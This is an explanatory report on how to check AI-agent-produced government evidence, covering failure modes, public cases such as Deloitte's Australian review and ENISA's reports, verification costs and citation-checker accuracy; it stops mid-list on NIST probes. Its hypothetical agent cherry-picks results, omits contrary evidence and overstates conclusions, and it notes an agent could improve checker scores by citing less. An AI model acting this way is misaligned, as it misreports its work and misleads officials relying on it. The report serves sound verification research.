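# Research that could make AI-produced government evidence cheaper and more reliable to verify

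## What has to be checked in AI-produced government evidence, and what checking costs

Government evidence is the research reviews, statistics, evaluations and forecasts that officials use to make or justify a public decision. For example, officials may use it to find out whether a job subsidy worked or to write the terms of a grant programme. Staff, consultants and academics used to produce nearly all of it by hand. AI agents, which are language models that can run searches, write code and operate other software, now do a growing part of the work. Agent-produced analysis is any analysis in which an agent searched, computed or wrote over many steps with little human input.

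Somebody still has to check whether the result is right, one claim at a time. A claim is the smallest statement in a report that a reader can check on its own. "The subsidy cost €41 million in 2024 and raised youth employment" contains two claims, which need quite different checks. A verifier is any program, model or person that judges a claim.

### From a question to a report

In a hypothetical case, a labour ministry asks an AI agent whether a subsidy for employers who hire people under 25 raised youth employment. The agent turns the question into search terms, searches scholarly indexes and the open web, keeps 40 of the several hundred documents it finds, and notes what each one found. Then it downloads payroll records and writes a program to compare subsidised firms with similar unsubsidised ones. The first run crashes on a date format. The agent repairs the program, drops firms with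 missing data, tries another comparison group and runs it again. After a dozen runs, it has a dozen sets of results. It picks one and writes a 30-page report around it, with footnotes in the ministry's house style. In the summary, it concludes that the subsidy raised youth employment by 4 percent and recommends that the ministry extend it.

Any of these steps can go wrong, in ways that call for different checks:

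- An invented source: a footnote names a study that nobody wrote, with a plausible author, journal and page range.
- A real source that does not support the claim: the study exists, but it covers workers over 30, or it found no effect.
- A number from the wrong run: the 4 percent comes from the seventh run, before the agent removed duplicate records, and the last run gave 2.5.
- Faulty code: the program counts a worker who changes firms as a new hire. It finishes without an error message and the output looks ordinary.
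- A selective method: out of twelve defensible comparisons the agent reports the one with the largest effect and leaves the other eleven in the folder.
- Omitted evidence: two evaluations from neighbouring countries found that firms used the subsidy to replace older workers, and the report mentions neither.
- A conclusion that goes beyond the findings: the data cover one region in a boom year, and the summary recommends a national programme.

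Human analysts do all of these things too. But a person who invents a source usually knows they are doing it and knows the consequences they could face, which keeps the number of invented sources down. A language model can invent a source even when it is only tidying a bibliography.

The failures also differ in what a checker needs to catch them. A checker can expose most invented sources with an internet connection, but needs the records of every run to catch a number taken from the wrong one. A report that omits evidence can mislead even if every claim in it is true. Nothing in the report points to the omission, so only a fresh search or a reader who already knows the literature will reveal it.

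### Failures that became public

The best-documented case is Australian. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software that apply to people who must meet conditions to keep their welfare payments. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025. The following month a welfare academic gave a list of errors to a journalist, whose query to the department is included in the department's *Documents released under FOI* (freedom of information law). The list included two books credited to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither exists, and a law journal article that did not appear to exist either. It also included a real article by Terry Carney, which Deloitte had cited under the wrong title in a footnote justifying design principles for the software.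 According to the query, the article does not support Deloitte's claim, because Carney argues in it against excessive conditions on welfare.

Deloitte staff used generative AI tools for two publishing tasks shortly before delivering the report, according to the firm's letter of 2 September 2025 in the Australian Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/084*. They used the tools to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations to fit a style guide. For the citations, staff pasted in the full source list and the draft citations. Deloitte's investigation confirmed that the tools had introduced the citation errors. People reviewed the output before it went into the report, but they corrected only some of the errors. Deloitte (2025) later apologized and conceded that its staff had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes.

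Correcting the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) took months. A version published on 3 October 2025 removed more than a dozen errors, according to the news site Region, and the department's page for the review records a further corrected version on 3 February 2026. The department demanded that Deloitte repay the final instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11, and a department spokesperson confirmed to CFO Dive that Deloitte had refunded more than A$97,000 of a contract originally worth about A$440,000. Deloitte maintains that the September corrections do not change its findings or recommendations. That may well be true, but the review also used a separate AI toolchain, with the department's consent, to analyse the system's code, and correcting footnotes does not test whether that analysis was right.

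The European Union Agency for Cybersecurity, ENISA, had a lower error rate over many more references. In one of two ENISA reports, 26 of 492 footnotes (5.3 percent) were wrong, according to a count by the magazine Der Spiegel cited in heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*. Researchers at Westfälische Hochschule, a German university, became suspicious of the text and clicked on its links. One dead link, supposedly to a Microsoft page, contained "APT29", a name for a Russian hacking group that Microsoft itself calls Midnight Blizzard. The researchers inferred from details like this that a language model had made up the addresses. ENISA admitted "deficiencies" and human error, and said that it had let AI make minor editorial revisions. It has not been established that AI produced the false links, though the inference is fairly strong. *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur,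 Lella and colleagues, 2025), the agency's October report, now includes a log with entries for December 2025 and January 2026 that both read "References edited". A reader who relied on the October text cannot tell from the log which footnotes changed.

The US Department of Health and Human Services issued notices setting new terms for grants under the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program, to which Congress had given $101 million for 2026. The notices required grantees to teach "body literacy", a loosely defined idea about understanding how a healthy body functions, and cited public health studies about it. In *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), decided on 19 August, a judge of the US District Court for the District of Columbia wrote that these studies appeared either not to exist or not to support the statements attached to them, and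 called that "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". This is an inference from the pattern of errors, and the judge made no finding about how the department had written the notices.

In that case, a declaration filed by the plaintiffs reported that five of the seven cited articles could not be found as cited. It said that two appeared to be invented and three had titles similar to articles in other journals. The judge blocked the new policy while the lawsuit continues but did not reinstate the grants that the department had already cancelled. The citations were one of many faults, along with vague requirements and unexplained policy changes. The judge also found that the department had apparently failed to consider a large body of evidence against the idea that birth control risks later infertility. This omission came to light because the plaintiffs had a witness who knew the research.

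*Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) reports five cases in which AI-generated text or citations slipped into official or quasi-official documents, including in South Africa.

The problems reported in the Australian, European and American documents were mostly with references, and in each case outsiders raised them after publication. This is good evidence that basic checks were not done or did not work. But it is a poor guide to how common agents' other failures are, because references are the one part of a government report that any reader can check without permission. Nobody outside the Australian department could have noticed a number from the wrong run, for example, because nobody outside had the runs.

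### Why checking has become the expensive part

One click is enough to find a dead link, as Christian Dietrich, one of the researchers who examined the ENISA reports, complained ("all it would have taken was one click"), but most of the other failures take far more work to find. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) offers an economic model that explains why this difference matters more each year. In their model, the cost to automate a task falls exponentially as computing power and recorded knowledge accumulate. The cost to verify the result falls slowly if at all, because it depends on human time and on how long it takes to find out whether an answer was right. The gap between what agents can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens. The paper calls this the measurability gap.

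On this account, AI first caught on in chat, images and short pieces of code because a person can judge the output in seconds. Longer tasks with higher stakes fall into the model's "Runaway Risk Zone", where work is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Competition still pushes firms to use agents there, because firms keep the savings while others carry much of the risk. Catalini and colleagues also warn against having AI check AI, arguing that models share blind spots and so produce false confidence.

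This is a theoretical model of a whole economy, and its cost curves are more assumed than measured. Its weakest point, when applied to government evidence, is the assumption that human time must limit verification. The claims in a report vary enormously in how long they take to check. A program can test 492 links in a few minutes, but a specialist may need a week to check whether the 4 percent in the labour ministry's summary is right. The gap is real for the second kind of claim, but how much of a typical report consists of such claims is an empirical question that the model leaves open.

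A small experiment shows how long a thorough audit can take. In 2020, the political scientist Andy Hall published a paper on voting by mail. Hall recounts in *The 100x Research Institution* that Anthropic's AI system Claude later reproduced the paper's findings and extended them with new data in less than an hour, for about ten dollars. He then asked Graham Straus, a doctoral student who had not worked on the project, to audit the result, which took several days. Straus first did the whole update without AI, collecting the new data from primary sources, cleaning it and writing his own code. Then he read Claude's code line by line, looking for mistakes that would explain any differences between their results.

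Claude did well. It assigned 29 of 30 California counties the correct date for the change in voting rules, and its data correlated above 0.999 with those Straus had gathered. It also missed some races, skipped calculations for which it had the inputs, and documented its work poorly. (A correlation compares entries that both datasets contain, so a very high one is compatible with missing races.)

Hall estimates that a very skilled graduate student would need two full days for the extension, which would cost $1,040 at $65 an hour. The $10 for Claude is also an estimate, based on Claude Opus 4.5's prices for about a million tokens of input and 200,000 of output (tokens are the word fragments by which AI companies charge). The $1,040 is a low figure for the audit, because Straus did the manual work and then read the code as well. On these estimates, checking accounts for about 99 percent of the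 cost of a verified result.

One audit by one person cannot establish a general ratio, which could be higher or lower than the one found here. Straus used about the most thorough method there is, essentially redoing the work, and when checking requires that, automation saves nothing, whatever the agent charges. Cheaper methods exist, but they catch less. On the other hand, this task was favourable because it had a known method and a published paper to follow. A ministry's question seldom comes with a published answer to compare against, and Hall reports that Claude drifted when it moved on to novel analyses.

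Straus was able to audit the study because he had the skills to conduct it himself. Catalini and colleagues worry that if agents take over the routine work junior analysts learn from, fewer of those analysts will become able to check it.

### The basic sum

No government can check everything as Straus did, and none should try. The sensible amount of checking is the amount that makes this sum smallest:

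total cost = cost of checking + expected loss from the errors that checking misses

To put numbers in, suppose a report has *N* claims and a share *b* of them is wrong. The checkers find a share *r* of the wrong ones, and each error they miss does harm worth *L* on average. With *C* for the cost of checking, the total is

*C* + *N* × *b* × (1 − *r*) × *L*

With no checking, *C* and *r* are both zero, so the total cost is the harm, *N* × *b* × *L*. Perfect checking eliminates the harm and leaves only *C*. An extra check is worth making when it prevents more expected harm than it costs.

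In an invented example, a report has 200 claims, of which 10 are wrong, and a person needs 12 minutes on average to check each claim. Checking them all takes 40 hours, which costs $2,600 at Hall's rate of $65 an hour. If the person catches all ten errors, finding each one takes four hours and costs $260. Full checking by hand is then worth the money if the average missed error does more than $260 of harm. That average hides large differences between errors, because a wrong page number does less harm than that, while a wrong figure in the summary, on which a minister bases a budget, does many times more.

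Suppose the agent improves and only two of the 200 claims are wrong. The checker still needs 40 hours, so each error now takes an average of 20 hours to find, at a cost of $1,300. Better agents make a report safer to leave unchecked and make checking look like a waste, but an error that gets through does as much harm as before.

How much checking is worthwhile also depends on whose losses are counted. Deloitte's refund was a little over a fifth of the contract price. A consultant who expects to lose no more than that, plus some embarrassment, will rationally check less than the public would want, because other people bear any harm from a bad decision.

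### Four measures of a verifier

The base rate (*b* in the formula) is the share of claims that are wrong before anyone checks them. A verifier's recall (*r*) is the share of wrong claims it catches. Two more measures describe a verifier's false alarms, which are sound claims it flags as wrong. Suppose a program checks the 200 claims and flags 27, of which 8 are wrong and 19 are sound.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
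|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all claims that are wrong before any check | 10 of 200, or 5% |
| Recall | Share of the wrong claims that the verifier flags | 8 of 10, or 80% |
| False alarm rate | Share of the sound claims that the verifier flags | 19 of 190, or 10% |
| Precision | Share of the flags that are real errors | 8 of 27, or 30% |

Because sound claims outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, wrongly flagging 10 percent of the sound claims means that seven flags in ten are mistaken. Someone has to look into each false alarm, and the cost of checking should include that time.

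Precision also changes with the base rate, even when the verifier stays the same. If the same program checked the seven citations in the American grant notices, five of them faulty by the plaintiffs' count, it would flag on average four of the faulty ones and 0.2 of the sound ones, for a precision of 95 percent. A buyer can learn very little from a vendor's precision figure without knowing the base rate behind it.

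Some verifiers certify claims as sound instead of flagging errors, and their precision is the share of certified claims that are sound. This measure makes a verifier look better than it is. In the example, the program lets 173 claims through and 171 of them are sound, which gives a precision of 99 percent. But a verifier that certified all 200 claims without reading them would still have a precision of 95 percent, even though it would catch none of the errors and so have a recall of zero.

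## Checking that cited sources exist

A source check tests whether a cited source exists and whether it supports the claim attached to it. Checking existence takes less work, because a program can look up most references in databases of published works (bibliographic indexes). But when the program finds no match, either the source doesn't exist or the index lacks it, and most of the difficulty is in telling which.

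### From a footnote to a verdict

Most published checkers work in roughly the same way:

1. Extract the reference list, preferably from the file in which the author wrote it. Text copied out of a PDF often loses its spaces and picks up fragments of tables.
2. Split each reference into fields: authors, title, journal or publisher, year and identifier. The usual identifier is a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that a publisher registers for each article.
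3. Look up the identifier and retrieve the title registered for it.
4. If that does not settle the matter, search several indexes for the title. Crossref holds the records that publishers register along with their DOIs, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar combine records from many sources, and Google Scholar also covers theses and some reports.
5. Score how closely the best record matches the reference.
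6. Send whatever remains to a person.

Many programs score the similarity of two titles by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other, dividing by the length of the longer title and subtracting the result from 1. Six changes in a 60-character title give a similarity of 90 percent. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, used that cut-off on 2.2 million references in computer science papers. Only 0.4 percent of the genuine references they examined scored 90 percent or less.

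The person who makes the final check has to search more patiently. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, which tested citations written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, the researchers tried Google Scholar, then the full author list, then the full title, and repeated this in four other databases. Finally, they opened the journal volume and issue where the article should have appeared. That last step is nearly conclusive for a journal article, but a ministry's working paper usually has no volume or issue to check.

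### A real identifier on the wrong work

If a citation's identifier resolves, some work exists, but it may not be the one cited. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, checked the references of 50 survey papers about language models and found 41 real works cited with a faulty identifier. In 30 of these, the identifier belonged to a different work. A program that only tests whether identifiers resolve would miss all 30 errors.

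A citation can also pair a real identifier with false details. One survey cited the well-known paper Self-Refine with its correct identifier, but with an invented author list and "with GPT-4" added to the title. İlter calls such references chimeric because they combine pieces of real publications into one that does not exist. Looking up the identifier makes the reference seem genuine, and the error shows only when the other fields are compared with those of the real paper.

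Folding the fields into a single score can hide the mismatch again. The checker in Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, gives each field up to 100 points and computes

score = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × journal

A score of 80 or more counts as verified, 60 to 79 as partial and anything lower as likely hallucinated. A fake citation with a real title, invented authors and the wrong journal scores 60, so it counts as partial. If the program fails to extract the authors, it uses the title's score in place of theirs, and the same fake scores 85 and counts as verified.

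Given 100 known fake references from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference, the checker labelled 66 as likely hallucinated, 28 as partial and 6 as verified. The partial ones averaged 94 points for title and 8 for authors, which is a good reason to show reviewers the separate scores. The test included no genuine references, so it does not measure how often the checker wrongly flags real ones.

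Comparing authors can also fail, because the program must first find the right record. İlter's automated author comparison flagged only two of nine chimeric references. Of the seven it missed, five had titles so altered that the search did not find the real work, and the program classified the other two as variant titles.

### Two large audits

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in about 2.5 million papers. Most of the papers were preprints (papers posted before peer review), and the rest were a sample from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. Their program found 95.1 percent of the titles in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. A language model then removed entries that were not academic references and repaired badly extracted titles, which reduced the unmatched share to 1.54 percent. A Google Scholar search found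 some of the remaining titles.

The unmatched share stayed fairly level until late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues attribute that earlier level to formatting errors and gaps in the indexes, and count only the rise above it as invented references. By August 2025 the excess ranged from 0.21 percent of references on the biology server bioRxiv to 1.91 percent on SSRN, which hosts working papers in social science and law. They estimate 146,932 invented references for 2025, assuming trends up to August continued through December.

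This estimate describes a population of references and does not classify any single one. Suppose that 60 of every 10,000 references were unmatched before 2022 and 100 are now. The excess is 40, but there is no way to tell which 40, so anyone who accuses an author because of one unmatched reference will be wrong 60 percent of the time.

The estimate also depends on ordinary errors staying constant. If researchers began citing more blog posts or very new preprints after 2022, some of those would be wrongly counted as invented. The excess is larger in fields where more of the writing shows signs of AI use, which supports the explanation that AI invented the citations. But the method misses fakes that borrow a real title, and it accepts any title that several papers cite, even if they all copied the same fake.

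In *Fabricated citations*, an audit published in *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) checked the 97.1 million references that carried a PubMed number in 2,471,758 open-access papers from PubMed Central. They compared the title in each reference with the title registered under its number. After filtering out formatting differences, partly with a language model, they searched four databases for the references that still didn't match, and called a reference fabricated if none of the databases contained it. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

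Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 and put the system's precision at 91 percent. Nobody measured its recall, which is probably low. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, twice what Topaz and colleagues found in more than three years of PubMed Central's open-access papers. An invented article has no PubMed number, so the *Lancet* audit included a fake reference only if it carried another work's number. The audit excluded 23 percent of references, including fakes without a number. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, says in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) that the letter also left out considerable detail about its methods.

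The audit cannot show that AI caused the rise, because paper mills, which sell fraudulent manuscripts, also invent references. For a ministry, the cause matters less than which papers contain the fake references. Review articles had a fabrication rate 57 percent higher than other papers, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), and policy staff rely heavily on reviews. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4 percent of the affected papers at the time of the audit. An agent that searches the literature will therefore keep finding these papers.

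Of the papers with fabricated references, 91 percent had only one or two, which makes spot checks unreliable. If two references in a list of 100 are invented, a random check of ten misses both 81 percent of the time. Since looking up a reference takes little effort, it makes more sense to check every one.

### A re-audit that overturned its own first version

İlter's study has an unusual history. Its first version, in January 2026, reported that 17.0 percent of the citations in the 50 survey papers could not be traced to anything. A reader asked how that figure fitted the paper's own breakdown of errors, and İlter went back to the data. The second version, in November, read the reference lists from the authors' source files instead of from PDFs and put every reference into a category:

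| Result of the automated check | References |
|---|---|
| Verified | 8,645 |
| Real work with a faulty identifier | 41 |
| Partial match, no match, or an identifier for another work | 326 |
| Grey literature, software, datasets and web pages | 261 |
| Not checked, because a lookup failed or the entry was too short | 8 |
| Total | 9,281 |

Without the last two categories, 9,012 checkable references remain. İlter then reviewed the 326 doubtful ones by hand. Most were real. Of these, 189 turned up under the cited title or a later one, 19 were missing from the indexes, and 18 had been garbled in extraction. Another 79 were grey literature that the program had not recognised. Four had an altered title or author, and four remained unresolved. The other 13, or 0.14 percent of the checkable references, were fabrications, and nine of those were chimeric. The first version's rate was about 120 times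 as high.

Most of the difference came from errors in reading the PDFs. Where the space after a DOI had disappeared, the original program read the next words as part of the DOI, which then failed to resolve. None of the 939 citations it had labeled phantoms was fabricated. The new check automatically verified 652 of them as real works, and another 208 matched no reference, probably because they were scraps of tables and captions. The original program had also extracted nothing from 16 of the papers, which contained nine of the 13 fabricated citations.

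The new figure is much better founded but probably a little low. The automated check compared titles and not authors, so a fake with a real title and invented authors would have passed as one of the 8,645 verified references. İlter also judged 280 of the 326 doubtful cases without searching for each one. An AI assistant prepared the verdicts, and no second person checked them. Still, only a very large number of missed fakes could bring 0.14 percent close to 17 percent. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, likewise found that most suspicious references were mismatched records or ordinary irregularities, although 30 were invented.

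### What a low base rate does to a good detector

With base rate *b*, recall *r* and false alarm rate *f*, a detector's precision is

*b* × *r* / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

A detector that catches every fake and wrongly flags only 1 percent of sound references would flag all 13 fakes among İlter's 9,012 references, along with about 90 of the 8,999 sound ones. Only about 13 percent of its flags would be correct. For half of them to be correct, its false alarm rate would have to be about 0.14 percent.

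The ENISA report has a much higher base rate, so about 85 percent of the same detector's flags would be correct there, if it could keep its false alarm rate to 1 percent on a list full of web links.

Current tools have error rates well above 1 percent. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five tools on 104 references they had checked by hand, 33 of which were problematic. One of the tools was CheckIfExist. The paper describing it, *CheckIfExist* (Abbonato, 2026), reports no error rates. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) built a larger test of 2,526 computer science references and made most of the faulty ones by altering real entries. The percentages for the first five tools below are calculated from Badalova and Mayr's counts.

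| Checker | Where it looks | Recall | False alarm rate | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | Five indexes, then a web search for suspicious cases | 97% | 51% | Badalova and Mayr |
| CheckIfExist | Crossref, Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex | 94% | 48% | Badalova and Mayr |
| Hallucinator | Nine or more sources, including PubMed | 88% | 39% | Badalova and Mayr |
| HalRef | Four indexes | 73% | 75% | Badalova and Mayr |
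| HalluCiteChecker | Three databases, mainly computer science | 55% | 28% | Badalova and Mayr |
| DOI lookup only | DOI registry | 22% | 4% | Kim and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Nowhere; the model judges from memory | 48% | 5% | Kim and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Nowhere; the model judges from memory | 91% | 15% | Kim and colleagues |
| GPT-5.1 with lookups | Crossref, OpenAlex, arXiv | 97% | 48% | Kim and colleagues |
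| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Indexes first, then a model with lookups | 99% | 4% | Kim and colleagues |

The two tests used different references and counted different faults, so rows from one can't be compared directly with rows from the other. Badalova and Mayr's set is also small, with 71 sound references. Still, their results suggest that wide coverage is not enough to prevent false flags, since Hallucinator searches the most sources and still flagged 28 of the 71. Badalova and Mayr also attribute false flags to poor extraction from PDFs and incomplete records.

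Looking references up can even make the results worse. GPT-5.1 tended to flag a reference as soon as one index returned nothing, although real papers are often missing from one index or another. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if every index lacks it or a record contradicts it. The last row of the table is a cascade, in which a cheaper check, bibtex-updater, runs first, settles the clear cases and passes only the uncertain ones to the more expensive model. The cascade's result is a best case, because the team developed bibtex-updater alongside the test. Even then, a 4 percent false alarm rate would mean more than 300 false alarms among İlter's references.

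Checking each flagged reference takes a person's time. When Xu and colleagues' program flagged 2,530 references, 16 research assistants took about a month to review each one at least twice, and they confirmed that 739 were invalid. If the assistants worked on this full-time, they spent about an hour per flagged reference, which at $65 an hour comes to roughly $225 for each invalid reference. If they worked part-time, the cost was lower.

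### Why government documents are harder

All these tests used scholarly references. Government reports also cite statutes, datasets, web pages and grey literature (reports, guidance and working papers published outside journals). *A Preliminary Search for Evidence on Government Software Engineering Practices* (2026) puts government reports in the most credible tier of grey literature. Scholarly indexes often omit them, however. If 40 of a report's 100 references are to these kinds of sources, a tool that flags every reference it can't find as fabricated can raise up to 40 false alarms.

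The problems that arise in checking a citation depend on the type of source. A statute may still exist after the cited section has been repealed or renumbered. A statistical office may revise a dataset under the same name and no longer keep the cited version on its site. Web pages move when a ministry reorganises, and a dead link doesn't show whether the page moved or never existed.

Some references are too vague to look up. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, a test of advice about surgery on children, 34 of the 40 citations from Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned guidelines too generally to identify a particular document. Publishers' websites can also block the programs that check citations. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), an AI judge could not verify 2.74 percent of 6,852 citations, and in at least 23.9 percent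 of those cases the site had refused access.

Scholarly references in a government document are much easier to check than its other references. *A dataset of scientific citations in U.S. patent Office Actions* took the scientific references in patent examiners' letters and matched them to records in OpenAlex, and 99 of 100 matches checked by hand were right. Zhao and colleagues expect invented references to be more common in government reports than in science, because there is less to check them against. That is plausible, but their audit covered no government reports.

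### Research that would help

The most useful first step would be to build a test set from real government reports, with each reference checked by hand and labelled by type. It would show how much existing indexes cover and where tools raise false alarms. A few thousand references would be enough to compare tools, but too few to precisely measure a base rate as low as İlter's.

An index of official publications would then fill the largest gap. It would need to give each document and version a permanent identifier and list the issuing body, date and old web addresses, in a form that programs can search. Parliaments, statistical offices and ministries already hold most of this information, but in separate systems. The index should also record where each entry came from. Zhao and colleagues found that Google Scholar lists a growing number of works only because other papers cite them, so a match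 there may itself come from a fabricated citation.

When an agent reads a web page, it can save a copy with the date and address at almost no cost. If the page later moves and the link breaks, a checker can open the copy instead of guessing why. An independent archive should hold the copy to guard against alteration.

Checkers also need a "cannot be checked" verdict that includes the reason. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, a test of AI advice on orthodontics, separates citations that a completed search did not find from those where the search failed. *RefVerifier* (2026), a tool for scientific manuscripts, labels references it cannot validate, such as unpublished manuscripts, separately from suspicious ones. For government evidence, the reasons should at least distinguish between a source that no index covers, a site that refused access and a reference too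 vague to search for.

A "cannot be checked" verdict protects honest authors, but an invented working paper attributed to a real ministry would get the same verdict as thousands of genuine ones. How often that happens is unknown, and finding out would mean tracing a random sample of these references by hand, if necessary by asking the ministries. Until then, the simplest safeguard is to require whoever submits a report to supply a copy of every source that a checker could not find.

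## Checking that a source supports the claim

A citation can correctly identify a real source that doesn't support the claim. An index could have shown that Deloitte gave the wrong title for Terry Carney's article, but only reading the article could show whether it supports Deloitte's claim. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a test of AI-written legal research in Chinese, therefore scores whether a source exists separately from whether it supports the claim "rather than merely sharing the same topic". These errors are hard to spot because the source and the claim share a topic.

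### One sentence, several verdicts

Suppose the labour ministry's report states, with a footnote to an evaluation, "In 2023, the hiring subsidy raised employment among people under 25 by 4 percent." Suppose also that the evaluators compared subsidised firms with similar unsubsidised firms in 2021 and 2022, and found that the subsidised firms employed 4 percent more workers aged 18 to 29. They warned that firms already planning to hire may have been more likely to apply for the subsidy.

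A verifier splits a sentence into claims, fetches the full text of the evaluation it cites, finds the relevant passage and compares each claim with it. Most systems use some version of four verdicts: the source supports the claim, partly supports it, contradicts it or doesn't address it.

| Part of the sentence | What the evaluators found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 4 percent | 4 percent more workers at subsidised firms | Supported |
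| People under 25 | Workers aged 18 to 29 | Partly supported |
| In 2023 | Data for 2021 and 2022 only | Silent |
| The subsidy raised employment | Subsidised firms employed more people, perhaps because growing firms applied | Partly supported |

A hurried reader would see a subsidy, young workers and 4 percent in both texts and check no further. Only the number is right, and it is the easiest part to check.

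### Splitting a sentence without losing its meaning

A verifier that doesn't split a claim into enough parts can accept the whole claim when the source supports only some of it. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports this as a recurring error in its own system, which treated some claims with several parts as single units.

Splitting a claim too much is as bad as splitting it too little. A program could turn the ministry's sentence into "there was a hiring subsidy", "young people's employment was higher" and "the difference was 4 percent". The evaluation supports all three, but none of them includes the original claim that the subsidy raised employment. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) focuses on this loss of context, and compares each retrieved passage with the full original claim as well as with the fragments.

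Other systems try to avoid losing meaning when they split a text into fragments. *Dr.Credit* (2026), a method for training research agents, instructs its verifier to preserve names, numbers, dates, comparisons, causes, conditions and qualifiers. *TriQua* (2026) adds a test of whether each fragment makes sense alone. For example, "the scheme helped them" fails if the original text identifies the scheme and who it helped. *DecMetrics* (2025) also filters out content that no source could confirm, such as hypothetical examples. In a government report, that would include most recommendations.

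The verifier must also work out which words a citation covers. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) warns its human annotators that a sentence's citation may sit in an earlier paragraph or in a list at the end. When one sentence has several citations, RefVerifier, the tool described in *Ref Verifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026), assigns each citation only its own stretch of text. It also applies looser criteria to cautious wording such as "may indicate", so that it does not penalise authors for hedging.

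RefVerifier found all 578 citing sentences in a sample of clean text, but only 93 percent of the citations in ten papers read as PDFs. A claim whose citation is missed gets no verdict, which makes the report look cleaner. Citation checkers also skip claims with no footnote, so an agent could improve its score by citing less.

### Getting hold of the right passage

Mocan and colleagues used a program to try to download free full texts for 992 references from 23 papers, and it succeeded for 57.6 percent. The rate was 86 percent in computer science and physics, 52 percent in mathematics and 35 percent in biomedicine. Of the 421 references that the program could not get, 231 had no free copy, 113 had a free copy that the program missed, and 77 lacked an identifier. When the researchers checked the downloads, 93 percent matched the cited work, so a few verdicts on whether a source supports a claim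 may be based on the wrong document.

Paywalls can also cause a tool to wrongly reject a citation. Reviewers who tried RefVerifier reported that it sometimes retrieved only the first pages, which publishers show for free, and then returned "Not Supported", its label for a source that contradicts the claim. It should have reported that it could not check the claim. A ministry with library subscriptions could reach more full texts, if its licences let programs read them.

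When the full text is unavailable, the abstract is an unreliable substitute, although it is much easier to search. RefVerifier placed a relevant passage among its top three for 98 percent of claims in a test on abstracts and 68 percent in a test on full papers. But abstracts usually leave out the age ranges and warnings that a policy claim depends on, and some overstate the paper's own results. *AutoVerifier* (Du, Dinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a quantum computing paper whose methods sections refer to the "best-performing instance", while its abstract and conclusion present the result as general. A verifier that read only the abstract would approve a report that repeated the exaggeration.

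Programs usually find passages by how similar they are to a claim in wording or meaning, but similarity is a poor guide to whether a passage supports the claim. For example, "The subsidy raised youth employment" and "the subsidy did not raise youth employment" have nearly identical wording but contradict each other. Goo, Kim and colleagues found that passages refuting a claim shared almost as much vocabulary with it as passages supporting it (*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, 2026). They also warn against cutting long passages short before checking them, because this made the rate of unsupported citations appear several times higher.

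When the search misses the relevant passage, the verdict is more likely to be wrong. RefVerifier's main model correctly judged about 73 of 100 test citations when given the passages that human annotators had marked, and about 64 when given the passages that the search had found, with partial support counted as support. Giving the model more time to reason made little difference in either case.

Tables and scans cause another kind of error. A program that converts a PDF to plain text may run a table's cells together, so that "4.0" loses the row and column labels that identify its age group and year. If a page is only an image, the program has to recognise the characters first, and if it misses the decimal point, 4.0 becomes 40. RefVerifier uses character recognition for such documents, but Mocan and colleagues do not report its accuracy on scans or on claims that rest on tables. That is a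 serious gap for government statistics, because many of the figures officials cite come from tables.

### NIST's evaluation probes

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops measurement methods and standards. Its *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI* describes an open-source test pipeline that doesn't have to find sources, because it starts with a research question and a collection of documents chosen by people. The pipeline splits the documents into chunks, assesses every chunk for relevance and writes a report with citations. It runs evaluation probes on every citation, each of which is a language model with a strict rubric for one aspect of citation quality. According to NIST's *Demo Codebase for agentic-research-measurement-probes*, the probes run each time the pipeline finishes a section of the report.

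There are three probes so far. NIST's *Building Measurement Probes into Agentic AI Ecosystems*, the slides from an April 2026 webinar, sets out what each one tests:

- Faithfulness: does the source support the claim? It must state or clearly imply the claim, and the sentence must not conflict with the cited text. The ministry's "in 2023" fails this test.
- Completeness: does the sentence convey the source's full message? A finding that "suggests" something must not become one that "proves" it, and important trade-offs must survive. The ministry's sentence fails because it omits the evaluators' warning about which firms applied.
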